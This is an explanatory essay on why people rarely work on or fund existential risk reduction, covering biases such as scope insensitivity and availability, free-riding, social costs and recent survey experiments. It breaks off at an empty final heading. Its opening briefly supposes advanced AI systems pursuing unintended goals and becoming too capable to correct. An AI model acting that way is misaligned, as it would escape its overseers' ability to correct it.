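# Psychological and Social Barriers to Working on or Funding Existential Risk Reduction

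## What existential risk work is, and what counts as a barrier to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war is one example, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any target. An engineered pandemic could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as the contagiousness of measles and the lethality of untreated rabies. Advanced AI systems could pursue goals that their makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to correct. A large enough asteroid could end human life, as one ended the age of the dinosaurs.

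An existential catastrophe differs from an ordinary disaster, however large, because it is permanent. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, explained the difference in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists can add up people's wellbeing over all future time, multiplying each moment by 1 if humanity still exists and by 0 if it does not. A war or depression lowers some terms in this sum for a while, but extinction makes every later term zero. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for about 3. Such figures rest largely on judgement because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

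Some people devote their careers or money to preventing these catastrophes, but far more don't, including many who say that prevention matters. They may have good reasons, and much of the difficulty in studying why they don't is distinguishing good reasons from other causes.

### The work and its funders

People who work on existential risk try to make catastrophes less likely or easier to survive. AI safety is research and policy work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and looking for ways to keep powerful systems under human control. Biosecurity specialists work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring waste water for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. Astronomers search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The field also needs people who are not scientists, and the career advice group 80,000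 Hours lists operations management, journalism and grantmaking among its recommended paths. Abbey Chaver, one of the grantmakers in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), began by mapping the research needed to secure AI systems, estimated how many people worked on each part, and then looked for people to fill the gaps.

Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies employ people to work on existential risk. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large funder. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) also lists the OpenAI Foundation, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and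 employees of the leading AI companies as funders of AI safety. Funders often support work on more than extinction risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* covers any severe harm on a global scale, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy, so a grant under that heading may not concern an existential risk.

Much of the field's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates this view by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but enormously worse if we also count the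 generations who would have followed.

But a person can support the work without being a longtermist. The Australian Treasury lecture reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI pays for itself even if future generations are given no weight. The calculations assume that the danger is real and that money can reduce it.

That second assumption concerns tractability, or how much of a problem extra work or money can be expected to solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls this "solvability" and describes it as the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort now going into it. Ageing, the framework's cautionary example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists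 believe it is very hard to do anything about.

### Expected value

Arguments for existential risk work usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or pay for a rescue that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The certain option has an expected value of 1 life, and the rescue has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives. By this measure the rescue is 100 times better, although it would probably save no one.

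Some people dislike that likely failure in itself. In its framework, 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving a tenth of it for certain, but acknowledges that risk aversion can make the two unequal. Other people distrust the estimated chance of success. A commenter on the essay *On expected utility, part 2* pointed out that someone who is almost sure of saving one life must have a solid reason for thinking so, whereas a stated small chance of saving many may be a mistake.

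In the example above, only a large error would matter, because the rescue has the higher expected value unless its chance of success is below 1 in 1,000. Estimates about existential risk can be wrong by far more than that. If a project lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, its expected value is 8,000 lives, given 8 billion people alive. If the true reduction is one in ten billion, the expected value is less than one life, and the donor would have no track record to use in judging which figure is right.

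### Refusals, obstacles and barriers

A reasoned refusal is a considered judgement that the work is not worth doing, and it can rest on a low estimate of the risk. Leigh's lecture cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Other published estimates go as low as zero. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny therefore disagrees with the typical researcher in that survey, but nobody can yet check who is right.

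It can also rest on tractability, since a donor who cannot see what a grant would change has a reason not to make it. Under the 80,000 Hours framework, neglect is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Funders make the same point on the site of Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, noting that a problem may attract little money because progress on it is hard.

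The refusal can also be moral. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so people who never come to exist lose nothing by it. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of possible future people doesn't add to the harm, so relieving present suffering matters more by comparison. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), writing from within the field at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that its most influential approach depends on moral views few people hold. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. They also object to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a lasting failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition,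 a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would belong in the same category as nuclear extinction. Someone who wants to prevent extinction could still decline to join the field because they reject this reasoning.

A barrier is anything other than such a judgement that keeps a person from working on or funding existential risk reduction. Some barriers are practical, such as lacking a job, money or training. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety posts. One of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grantmakers recently recommended a grant that fully supported a master's graduate in Europe for several months so that they could leave a job and move into the field. Funders can also be short of founders even while junior research posts are scarce. Coefficient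 Giving offers first grants of $200,000 to $2 million to people who will start AI safety nonprofits, and the podcast page for 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power* describes finding people to take the money as the hard part.

The remaining barriers are psychological or social. A person may find the subject too frightening to think about, expect colleagues to laugh, or feel that people of their politics or profession do not do this kind of work. A label can also put people off. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported on the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". An official who agrees with every argument for AI safety might avoid it because of that baggage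 alone. Another might avoid it after studying the movement and deciding that its critics are right, which would be a reasoned rejection of the movement, though not necessarily of the cause.

### Telling them apart

A rough test is to remove the possible explanations for a refusal one at a time. Suppose someone is offered a paid position, with training, that suits their skills. If they accept, the obstacle was practical. If they decline, they could be given time to consider the best arguments on both sides, then answer again without any friend, colleague or employer ever learning their choice. A donor could similarly be offered a way to give anonymously. If privacy changes the person's answer, the barrier was social. If they still decline and can explain why, their refusal is probably a reasoned one.

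The test works better as a guide to thought than as a measurement, partly because fear does not go away in private. Trevor Levin, who now makes grants for AI policy at Coefficient Giving, said in an interview for *Day in the Life* that as a student he read a great deal of 80,000 Hours material but still felt "completely uncompelled" by AI work and preferred housing policy. Then Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in the month that COVID-19 shut down much of the world, and the two together made catastrophic risks "feel urgently real". The book contained arguments, while the pandemic was both evidence that global disasters happen and a shock. It is not clear from Levin's account, and may not have been clear to him, whether his earlier indifference was a judgement he later revised or a failure of imagination that events corrected.

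People who think the work is valuable but prefer another life are harder to classify. Preventing extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they helped, so a self-interested person can leave it to others without reasoning badly. If they would stand by that choice on reflection, it makes more sense to treat it as a refusal than as the result of a barrier.

Psychological and social pressures also draw people into existential risk work. Some may join because acting relieves their fear, and others because the field offers money and prestige. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding steer AI safety researchers away from ambitious problems, and that those who take the risk and fail receive neither "riches" nor "accolades". He was writing about people already in the field, but the same rewards could plausibly influence who enters it.

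Group loyalty is the more common accusation. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult. Both are hostile critics, and even if the movement did fund mainly its own members, that would not show that they are wrong about the risks. Still, Coefficient Giving says it funds both career changes into the field and projects to strengthen the effective altruism movement. A newcomer may get friends, a salary and beliefs from much the same people, and may later find it hard to tell how much the friends and salary influenced the beliefs. The same test applies here, which is whether the person would still do the work if their friends found it dull and another cause paid the same.

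### What each kind of evidence can show

Leigh's lecture gives a theoretical account of how incentives alone, without any psychological bias, could lead societies to spend too little on survival. Such an account can show that incentives would be sufficient to cause underspending, but not that they are what stops any particular person from working on or funding existential risk reduction.

Experiments are better at isolating causes, because researchers can change one thing and randomly assign people to the different versions, but they usually record only opinions. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that a short reminder of the long-term consequences made people more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. The study did not test whether participants would change careers or give up savings as a result.

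Surveys and interviews collect only the reasons that people are able and willing to give, so they may miss embarrassment, which is awkward to admit. They also seldom include people who have never heard of the field. First-hand accounts are more detailed but even more selective. The interviews with Levin and his colleagues, for example, appeared in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs on their teams, and all three speakers had already joined. A historical case, such as the change in how scientists regarded asteroid impacts, can show that ridicule fades, but several things tend to change at once, and a single case cannot separate their effects. Records of grants and jobs are the best guide to what people did, but they seldom include motives and leave out everyone who never applied.

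## What psychology and economics predict

When writers first tried to explain why so few people work on preventing extinction, nobody had run experiments on how people think about it, so they borrowed from research on other subjects. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the first systematic attempt in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), using findings about floods, insurance and causes of death to work out how people might judge a danger that could kill everyone. Economists have since offered explanations in which nobody makes a mistake. The two kinds of explanation often lead to different predictions about who will give money or change careers, and about what would persuade the rest.

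### Judging how likely extinction is

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, but it fails for events that are common but hard to recall, or rare but memorable. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how much attention newspapers gave to each cause of death.

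Floods are a closer parallel to extinction. People on flood plains have refused insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and a 1962 study suggested that they treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams can add to the problem by stopping the small floods that would remind people of the danger. People then take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets through does far more damage.

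If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, they will underestimate the probability of human extinction, because nobody remembers one. Donations and job applications should rise after a disaster that resembles the threat and fall as memories fade. Other things being equal, pandemic prevention should attract recruits more easily than AI safety, because people remember pandemics.

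Availability can also push estimates up. People in the 1978 study overestimated rare causes of death, and films have given most of us vivid images of the end of the world. The lack of past extinctions is also real evidence about some risks. Humans have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for a few hundred thousand years, which suggests that these rarely wipe out a species like ours. This record tells us much less about engineered pathogens, which are new.

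Vivid details can also distort the choice between projects. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, business students who were about to visit Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the whole trip, although the last policy included everything in the other two. Donors who think this way would pay more to stop one frightening scenario than to fund general protection against many.

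People also tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more strictly than welcome ones, which is known as motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky briefly suggests that the horror of extinction may lead people to search harder for arguments that it won't happen than for arguments that it will. If so, disbelief should be strongest among those with the most to lose by believing, such as researchers whose salaries depend on a dangerous technology. People should also find the danger easier to accept once they know of something they could do about it. But the same mechanism could lead the staff of existential risk organisations, whose salaries are also at stake, to exaggerate the danger.

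Yudkowsky wrote before the 2010s, when psychologists repeated many famous experiments and often failed to get the original results. Two biases related to motivated reasoning have good support from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events; a 1996 meta-analysis covered 53 experiments on it. The other is optimism bias, the belief that one is less likely than one's peers to get cancer or have a car accident. Optimism bias does not apply well to extinction, because nobody can be safer than their peers in an event that kills everyone. It better describes an engineer who thinks AI is dangerous but their own company's system is safe.

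Some people never weigh the evidence for existential risk because the idea sounds absurd. The phrase "end of the world" reminds them of prophets and disaster films, and they may judge the claim by its resemblance to those. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a fission chain reaction could make nuclear weapons possible, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", because he thought the chance too remote to investigate. People also laughed at asteroid researchers. If absurdity is the obstacle, better arguments will achieve little because people reject the claim before hearing them, and an endorsement from somebody they respect should achieve more.

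Dismissing a strange claim can still be sensible. Most people who have announced the end of the world had no good evidence, and nobody has time to investigate every such claim. Dismissal becomes a barrier when someone persists in it after credible evidence has appeared. Yudkowsky himself warned against diagnosing a bias instead of answering an argument: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Anyone who wants to attribute a sceptic's view of AI risk to bias must first show that the view is wrong.

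### Feeling the size of the loss

A person could accept that extinction is fairly likely and still care no more about it than about a much smaller disaster. This would be an example of scope insensitivity, in which concern, or willingness to pay, hardly rises with the number of people affected. The best-known evidence for it concerns birds rather than people.

For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls in 1991. Respondents read that ducks, geese and cranes were drowning in waste-oil ponds in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. The stated number of deaths was about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Respondents then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices,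 for the nets. After the researchers removed protest answers and implausibly large sums, about 285 answers remained for each version.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as described to respondents | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
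| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Saving 100 times as many birds raised the mean payment by only 10%, and statistical tests mostly found no reliable difference between the groups. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that respondents pictured a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and put a price on the feeling it gave them. Another theory is that people buy moral satisfaction, paying until they feel they have done their part, so the amount depends on the person rather than on the number of birds. On this theory, a donor who has just given to a food bank has little reason to give again, however much is at stake.

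This study warrants caution, partly because Exxon commissioned it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when the company expected officials to use such surveys to calculate the damages it owed. A finding that the surveys were unreliable would have suited Exxon, although the researchers reported no pressure from the company. The design also gave people sensible reasons to answer alike. All three versions proposed nets over the same ponds, so people who offered a fair share of the cost would name the same sum whichever version they saw. Many people in early focus groups were estimating the cost, and the team reworded the question to discourage this. Someone who cared more about the survival of the bird populations than about individual birds would also have seen little difference between losing 2% and losing almost none.

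Household budgets also limit the answers. A family that offered $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000 at the same rate. This objection matters less for existential risk, where a donor often has a fixed sum and only needs to decide where to send it. A graduate choosing a field can also pick the larger problem without spending more.

Later research has weakened the finding without overturning it. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended such surveys by citing more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people. He argued that insensitivity is not typical and that researchers can usually avoid it by describing clearly what people would be paying for. When he reanalysed the bird data without the most extreme answers, payments did rise with the number of birds, but he still counted the study as evidence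 of insensitivity. He also reanalysed a small repeat of the study, in which 87 people thought aloud as they answered. Their mean payments were $84, $62 and $122, but removing just the two largest answers made the means rise in the expected order.

*Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that when separate groups each valued one set of species, the group given the larger set offered significantly more. People who valued both sets did not offer significantly more for the larger one. One would expect the opposite, since it is easier to be consistent when people see both questions. Economists have since turned to arguing about how large an increase in willingness to pay is large enough, as Hanemann, Kanninen and colleagues did in *On the adequacy of scope test results*.

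Overall, the evidence suggests that people often pay more to prevent a larger harm, but not nearly in proportion to its size. In a drinking water study that Yudkowsky cites, the average offer rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the risk of death was about 600 times as large. Donors who think this way might give somewhat more to prevent extinction than to prevent a local disaster, but far too little to match the difference in lives.

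Psychic numbing is a related idea with two meanings. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term for the loss of feeling he found among survivors of Hiroshima, and later for the way the rest of the world lived with nuclear weapons. In his sense, people shut out a horror they could not otherwise bear. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term for a failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises Slovic's finding that sympathy can begin to fade with as few as two people in need.

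The two meanings lead to different advice. If people are avoiding thoughts of catastrophe because they are too distressing, they may need reassurance or something useful to do before they can face them. If people feel little in response to large numbers, a campaign should describe one person rather than billions. Slovic's version also goes further than scope insensitivity, because it implies that a higher death toll could reduce donations. That stronger claim is doubtful. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman used about a thousand participants to repeat a well-known experiment on whether people give more to a single named victim than to a statistical group, and found no such effect.

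Even people whose concern rises consistently with the number of deaths could miss what is special about extinction. Some research suggests that our concern about deaths follows a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more concern than going from 10 to 100. On that scale, going from 99% of humanity dying to everyone dying adds almost no concern.

Psychological distance is another possible explanation. According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to strangers, or that seem unlikely. Extinction can seem remote in several of these ways at once. Yudkowsky observed anecdotally that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to the idea of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive, as if discussing a novel. If distance is the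 problem, many people will agree that preventing extinction is important but never consider it when choosing a job. Those who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetime should be more likely to act, even if they care no more than others about future generations.

### Leaving it to others

Someone who believes in the danger and feels how serious it is may still wait for somebody else to act. Yudkowsky compares this to the bystander effect, which Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated in the 1960s by letting smoke into a room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. Groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, although at least one member would have done so about 98% of the time if each had acted as they would alone. A person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

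Psychologists usually give two reasons for the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. Each person feels less responsible, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed the effect in a 2011 meta-analysis but found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. If the effect applies to existential risk, a direct request to one person should work better than a general appeal, and recruiting should get easier as more people visibly join the field.

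Economists can explain why people wait even when they judge the risk correctly. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh called survival a global public good, since people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose a career in biosecurity would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death should value their own share of that benefit at $1. If all 8 billion people alive valued safety equally, the benefit to the world would be $8 billion. A selfish person who had estimated the risk perfectly would still turn the career down if it cost them more than $1.

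Governments face a similar problem, because a country that pays for safer laboratories bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. A large country may still benefit enough to pay for some of this itself, so the theory predicts some prevention, but too little.

Leigh described other incentives that worsen the problem. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote or pay us to prevent it. A politician who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to, and a voter gains almost nothing by studying the subject. Companies can sell more powerful technology, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals and later generations. A skilled scientist may therefore be paid more to increase a danger than to reduce it.

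Comparing what people would vote for with what they would donate is one way to distinguish these incentives from the biases. Leigh reports that the main version of Jones's calculations justifies spending more than 8% of GDP a year on AI risk, again with no weight on future generations. This supports a tax, because each taxpayer would benefit from everyone else's payments as well as their own. A well-informed but selfish person could vote for the tax and still donate nothing. Someone who underestimates the risk or cannot feel its scale would probably be unenthusiastic about both.

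Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, because people give to causes that bring them no material benefit, such as famine relief abroad. Part of their reward may be social, since friends and relatives tend to admire that kind of generosity. Existential risk work may not earn the same admiration.

### The social cost of helping

Roko (2010) argued in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that people who work on existential risk may even be penalized socially. The argument borrows from public choice theory, which applies economics to political decisions. A tariff, for example, can survive because a few producers gain a great deal from it and lobby hard, while millions of shoppers lose a few cents each and barely notice. Work on existential risk has the opposite pattern. Billions of people each become very slightly safer and do nothing in return,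 while the altruist's friends, partner and children lose time and money they would otherwise have received, and have good reason to object. Giving away a large share of one's income also leaves less to spend on status symbols, and the most efficient causes tend to sound the strangest.

Roko's evidence was anecdotal. He mentioned an unnamed but important figure in the field whose partner had pressed them to do less of the work, and described strained relations with his own family. He also cited experiments in which thinking about romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries, which he took as a sign that large donations would make them less attractive. In 2015 David Shanks and colleagues reported that all eight of their attempts to reproduce effects of this kind had failed.

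Commenters raised good objections at the time. One said that partners resent anything that takes up a person's time, altruistic or not. Others pointed out that saving children or birds makes a person more attractive, and that people can choose friends who share their interests. Roko accepted that a small gift to a conventional charity might benefit the giver, but insisted that giving on the scale best for the world would not.

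These objections narrow the theory, because they suggest the penalty depends on who one's friends are and how odd the cause sounds. If Roko is right, existential risk workers should cluster in a few cities and social circles where the work earns respect, and those with unsympathetic partners should be more likely to leave the field. The penalty should also shrink as the cause becomes respectable, even if the risk itself stays the same. Free-riding alone gives no reason to expect this, since respectability does not change anyone's share of the benefit.

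### Whether a higher risk makes people less willing to act

Most of these explanations suggest that people would do more if they believed the risk was higher. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the opposite could happen. They start from the familiar idea that people value the future less if they may not live to see it. Let *m* be the chance that a person dies in a given year from ordinary causes, and *M* the chance that humanity becomes extinct in that year. A selfish person values something they will enjoy in *t* years at (1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t* of its value today, which is their chance of still being alive.

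The two risks have different effects on people who care about their descendants. Children can enjoy what their parents did not live to see, so births can make up for ordinary deaths. If the population is stable and people care as much about their descendants as about themselves, *m* drops out of the formula and leaves (1 − *M*)^*t*. *M* remains because no descendants survive extinction. If people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1% a year, the value they place on a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61% of the value of the same benefit today. Long-term investments, including those in preventing extinction, then look less attractive to them.

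The model assumes that the birth rate and the yearly risks of death and extinction are constant, and that people have no other reason to prefer the present. It uses the risk that people believe in, which may differ from the true one. Growiec and Prettner offer the model as a possible reason for underinvestment in prevention, but they did not test it against people's actual behaviour.

With realistic numbers, the effect may be small. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over the coming century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. According to Leigh's lecture, economists commonly discount the future by 3% to 5% a year, and Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average rate was about 33%. Adding 0.18 percentage points would hardly matter to people who are already that impatient. The effect becomes substantial only for people who believe the risk is much higher, such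 as an even chance of extinction within ten years, which is equivalent to nearly 7% a year.

The paradox also depends on whether prevention cuts risk by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. In the simplest version of the model, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* more years, or 1,000 years if the annual risk is 0.1% and 100 years if it is 1%. A project that cuts this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about one year to humanity's expected future in the safer world and only a tenth of a year in the more dangerous one, so the paradox holds. But if the project instead removes a tenth of this year's risk, it adds about a tenth of a year in both worlds, and the greater danger is no reason to do less.

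The one exception Growiec and Prettner allow is that people may support prevention if they believe a particular measure would lower the risk. This is a large exception, because hardly anyone donates to a project they expect to fail. The model therefore applies best to fatalists, who think the danger is great and nothing can be done about it. Telling them the danger is even greater, without showing them a way to reduce it, would give them another reason to spend their money now.

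## Experiments on judging extinction and paying to prevent it

Yudkowsky had no experiments on extinction to cite, but since 2019 a few teams of psychologists have asked people about it. Most participants said that extinction would be terrible and that governments should do more to prevent it, so indifference doesn't explain well why the field is small. Their answers became less consistent when they had to compare extinction with other disasters or with other uses of money.

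### Whether extinction is worse than losing most of humanity

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Counting future generations, Parfit thought the difference between 99% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, though he expected most people to disagree.

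Schubert and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,251 British participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and lowered the toll of the smaller catastrophe to 80% to make recovery more believable. When the control group ranked the three outcomes, 83% put no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. Only 23% chose the second difference, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The majority answered as people would if they were counting deaths, because the first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is 20%.

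Four more groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, because the researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read the original outcomes along with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them. In the last, they read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

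The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and, in a shorter form, with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk reduction |
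|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not run | not run |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not run | not run |
| Long-term consequences stressed | 50% | 39% | not run | not run |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the changes from the control version were statistically significant except sterilisation in the American sample and utopia among people devoted to the cause, whose answers to the control version left little room for an increase.

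Adding a few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people had not thought about it. But participants who read those sentences also learned that the survivors would recover, which the control version did not mention. Control participants who assumed that civilisation would never return after losing 80% of its people had less reason to treat extinction as a separate kind of disaster.

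The utopia result is even less like people correcting a mistake, because losing a wonderful future is worse than losing an ordinary one. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse than others did. Someone who expects a bleak future could consider the question carefully and still give the answer Parfit expected from most people.

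Schubert and colleagues suspect that more reflection would lead more people to Parfit's view. They found that people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak support for their suspicion, because philosophers who have reflected on the question for years still disagree about it. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans thought that the first 80% of deaths mattered more. Some of these participants may hold a person-affecting view.

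Among people devoted to existential risk reduction, 24 of the 28 who answered the control version found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for joining the field. Participants could also have learned it in the field, since Parfit's argument is familiar in the places where the researchers recruited them, the Effective Altruism Newsletter and existential risk groups on social media. The other four prioritised existential risk without sharing the judgement, perhaps because they thought the deaths of everyone alive were reason enough.

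### How likely extinction would have to be

A person may think extinction would be terrible and still ignore it because they don't expect it to happen. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Both medians are higher than the very low estimates that would be expected if people judged probability by how easily they recall examples. A survey of 80 experts that the researchers cite had a median of 6%.

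These samples were small (185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants), and the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The wording of the question probably affects the answers too. In an earlier study, only about 3% of people expected extinction within 100 years. That is compatible with the newer result, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century would still expect it to happen later. But people who rarely use probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean only that something is unlikely.

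Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of American and 64% of Chinese participants set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough for its prevention to be the top priority.

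These thresholds look very high in terms of expected value. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. But someone might want large sums spent on preventing extinction without wanting it to be "the very highest priority". They might also doubt that the money would achieve much. Although 92% of the Americans agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, this doesn't show how much they thought it could be reduced, or at what cost.

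The answers about who could reduce the risk are more relevant to careers and donations. In a second American sample, 251 people rated how much various actors could meaningfully reduce it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). Governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9, non-profit organisations 3.9 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone with these beliefs could want their government to spend heavily on preventing extinction but see little point in donating or changing jobs themselves.

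### Two attempts to change people's priorities

If high probability thresholds keep extinction from coming first, lowering them should raise its priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower them in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be for society to make it the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

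The researchers hoped that the city would make the larger number easier to grasp. Suppose someone thinks that a 20% chance of losing the city is enough. That is an expected loss of 200,000 lives, the same as for a 0.0025% chance of losing all 8 billion people. Hardly anyone's threshold was that low, but the median was 9.5% in the group that had thought about the city, compared with 20% in the control group.

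Participants then divided limited resources between extinction prevention and each of five current issues: health care, education, law and order, transport and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). Although the city group had stated a lower threshold, its preferences were similar to the control group's. The city group averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54, a difference that chance could easily explain.

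In another experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. The examples included a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. About 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

The lesson did not change the thresholds or the priorities, which averaged −0.69 with it and −0.68 without it. But the median estimate of the risk was 5% among people who took the lesson and 12% among those who did not. Perhaps people who have just practised estimating probabilities choose their numbers more carefully. More of those who took the lesson ended up believing that extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

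A difference between control groups gives a reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Participants who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the expected value experiment, although both groups were American and had joined through the same website about two months apart. That gap is roughly twelve times the difference the city question made, and much too large to be due to chance.

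Small differences between the questionnaires might explain it. People in the city experiment had just imagined a risk that, if it happened, would certainly kill everyone in the world, and the comparison question repeated that everyone would die. People in the other experiment had first estimated how likely extinction was. The studies were not designed to test the effect of these differences, so the cause could be something else. Still, the results suggest that the way a question presents extinction can strongly affect people's priorities, even if lessons about probability do little to change them.

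### Why the same cause can rate high and rank low

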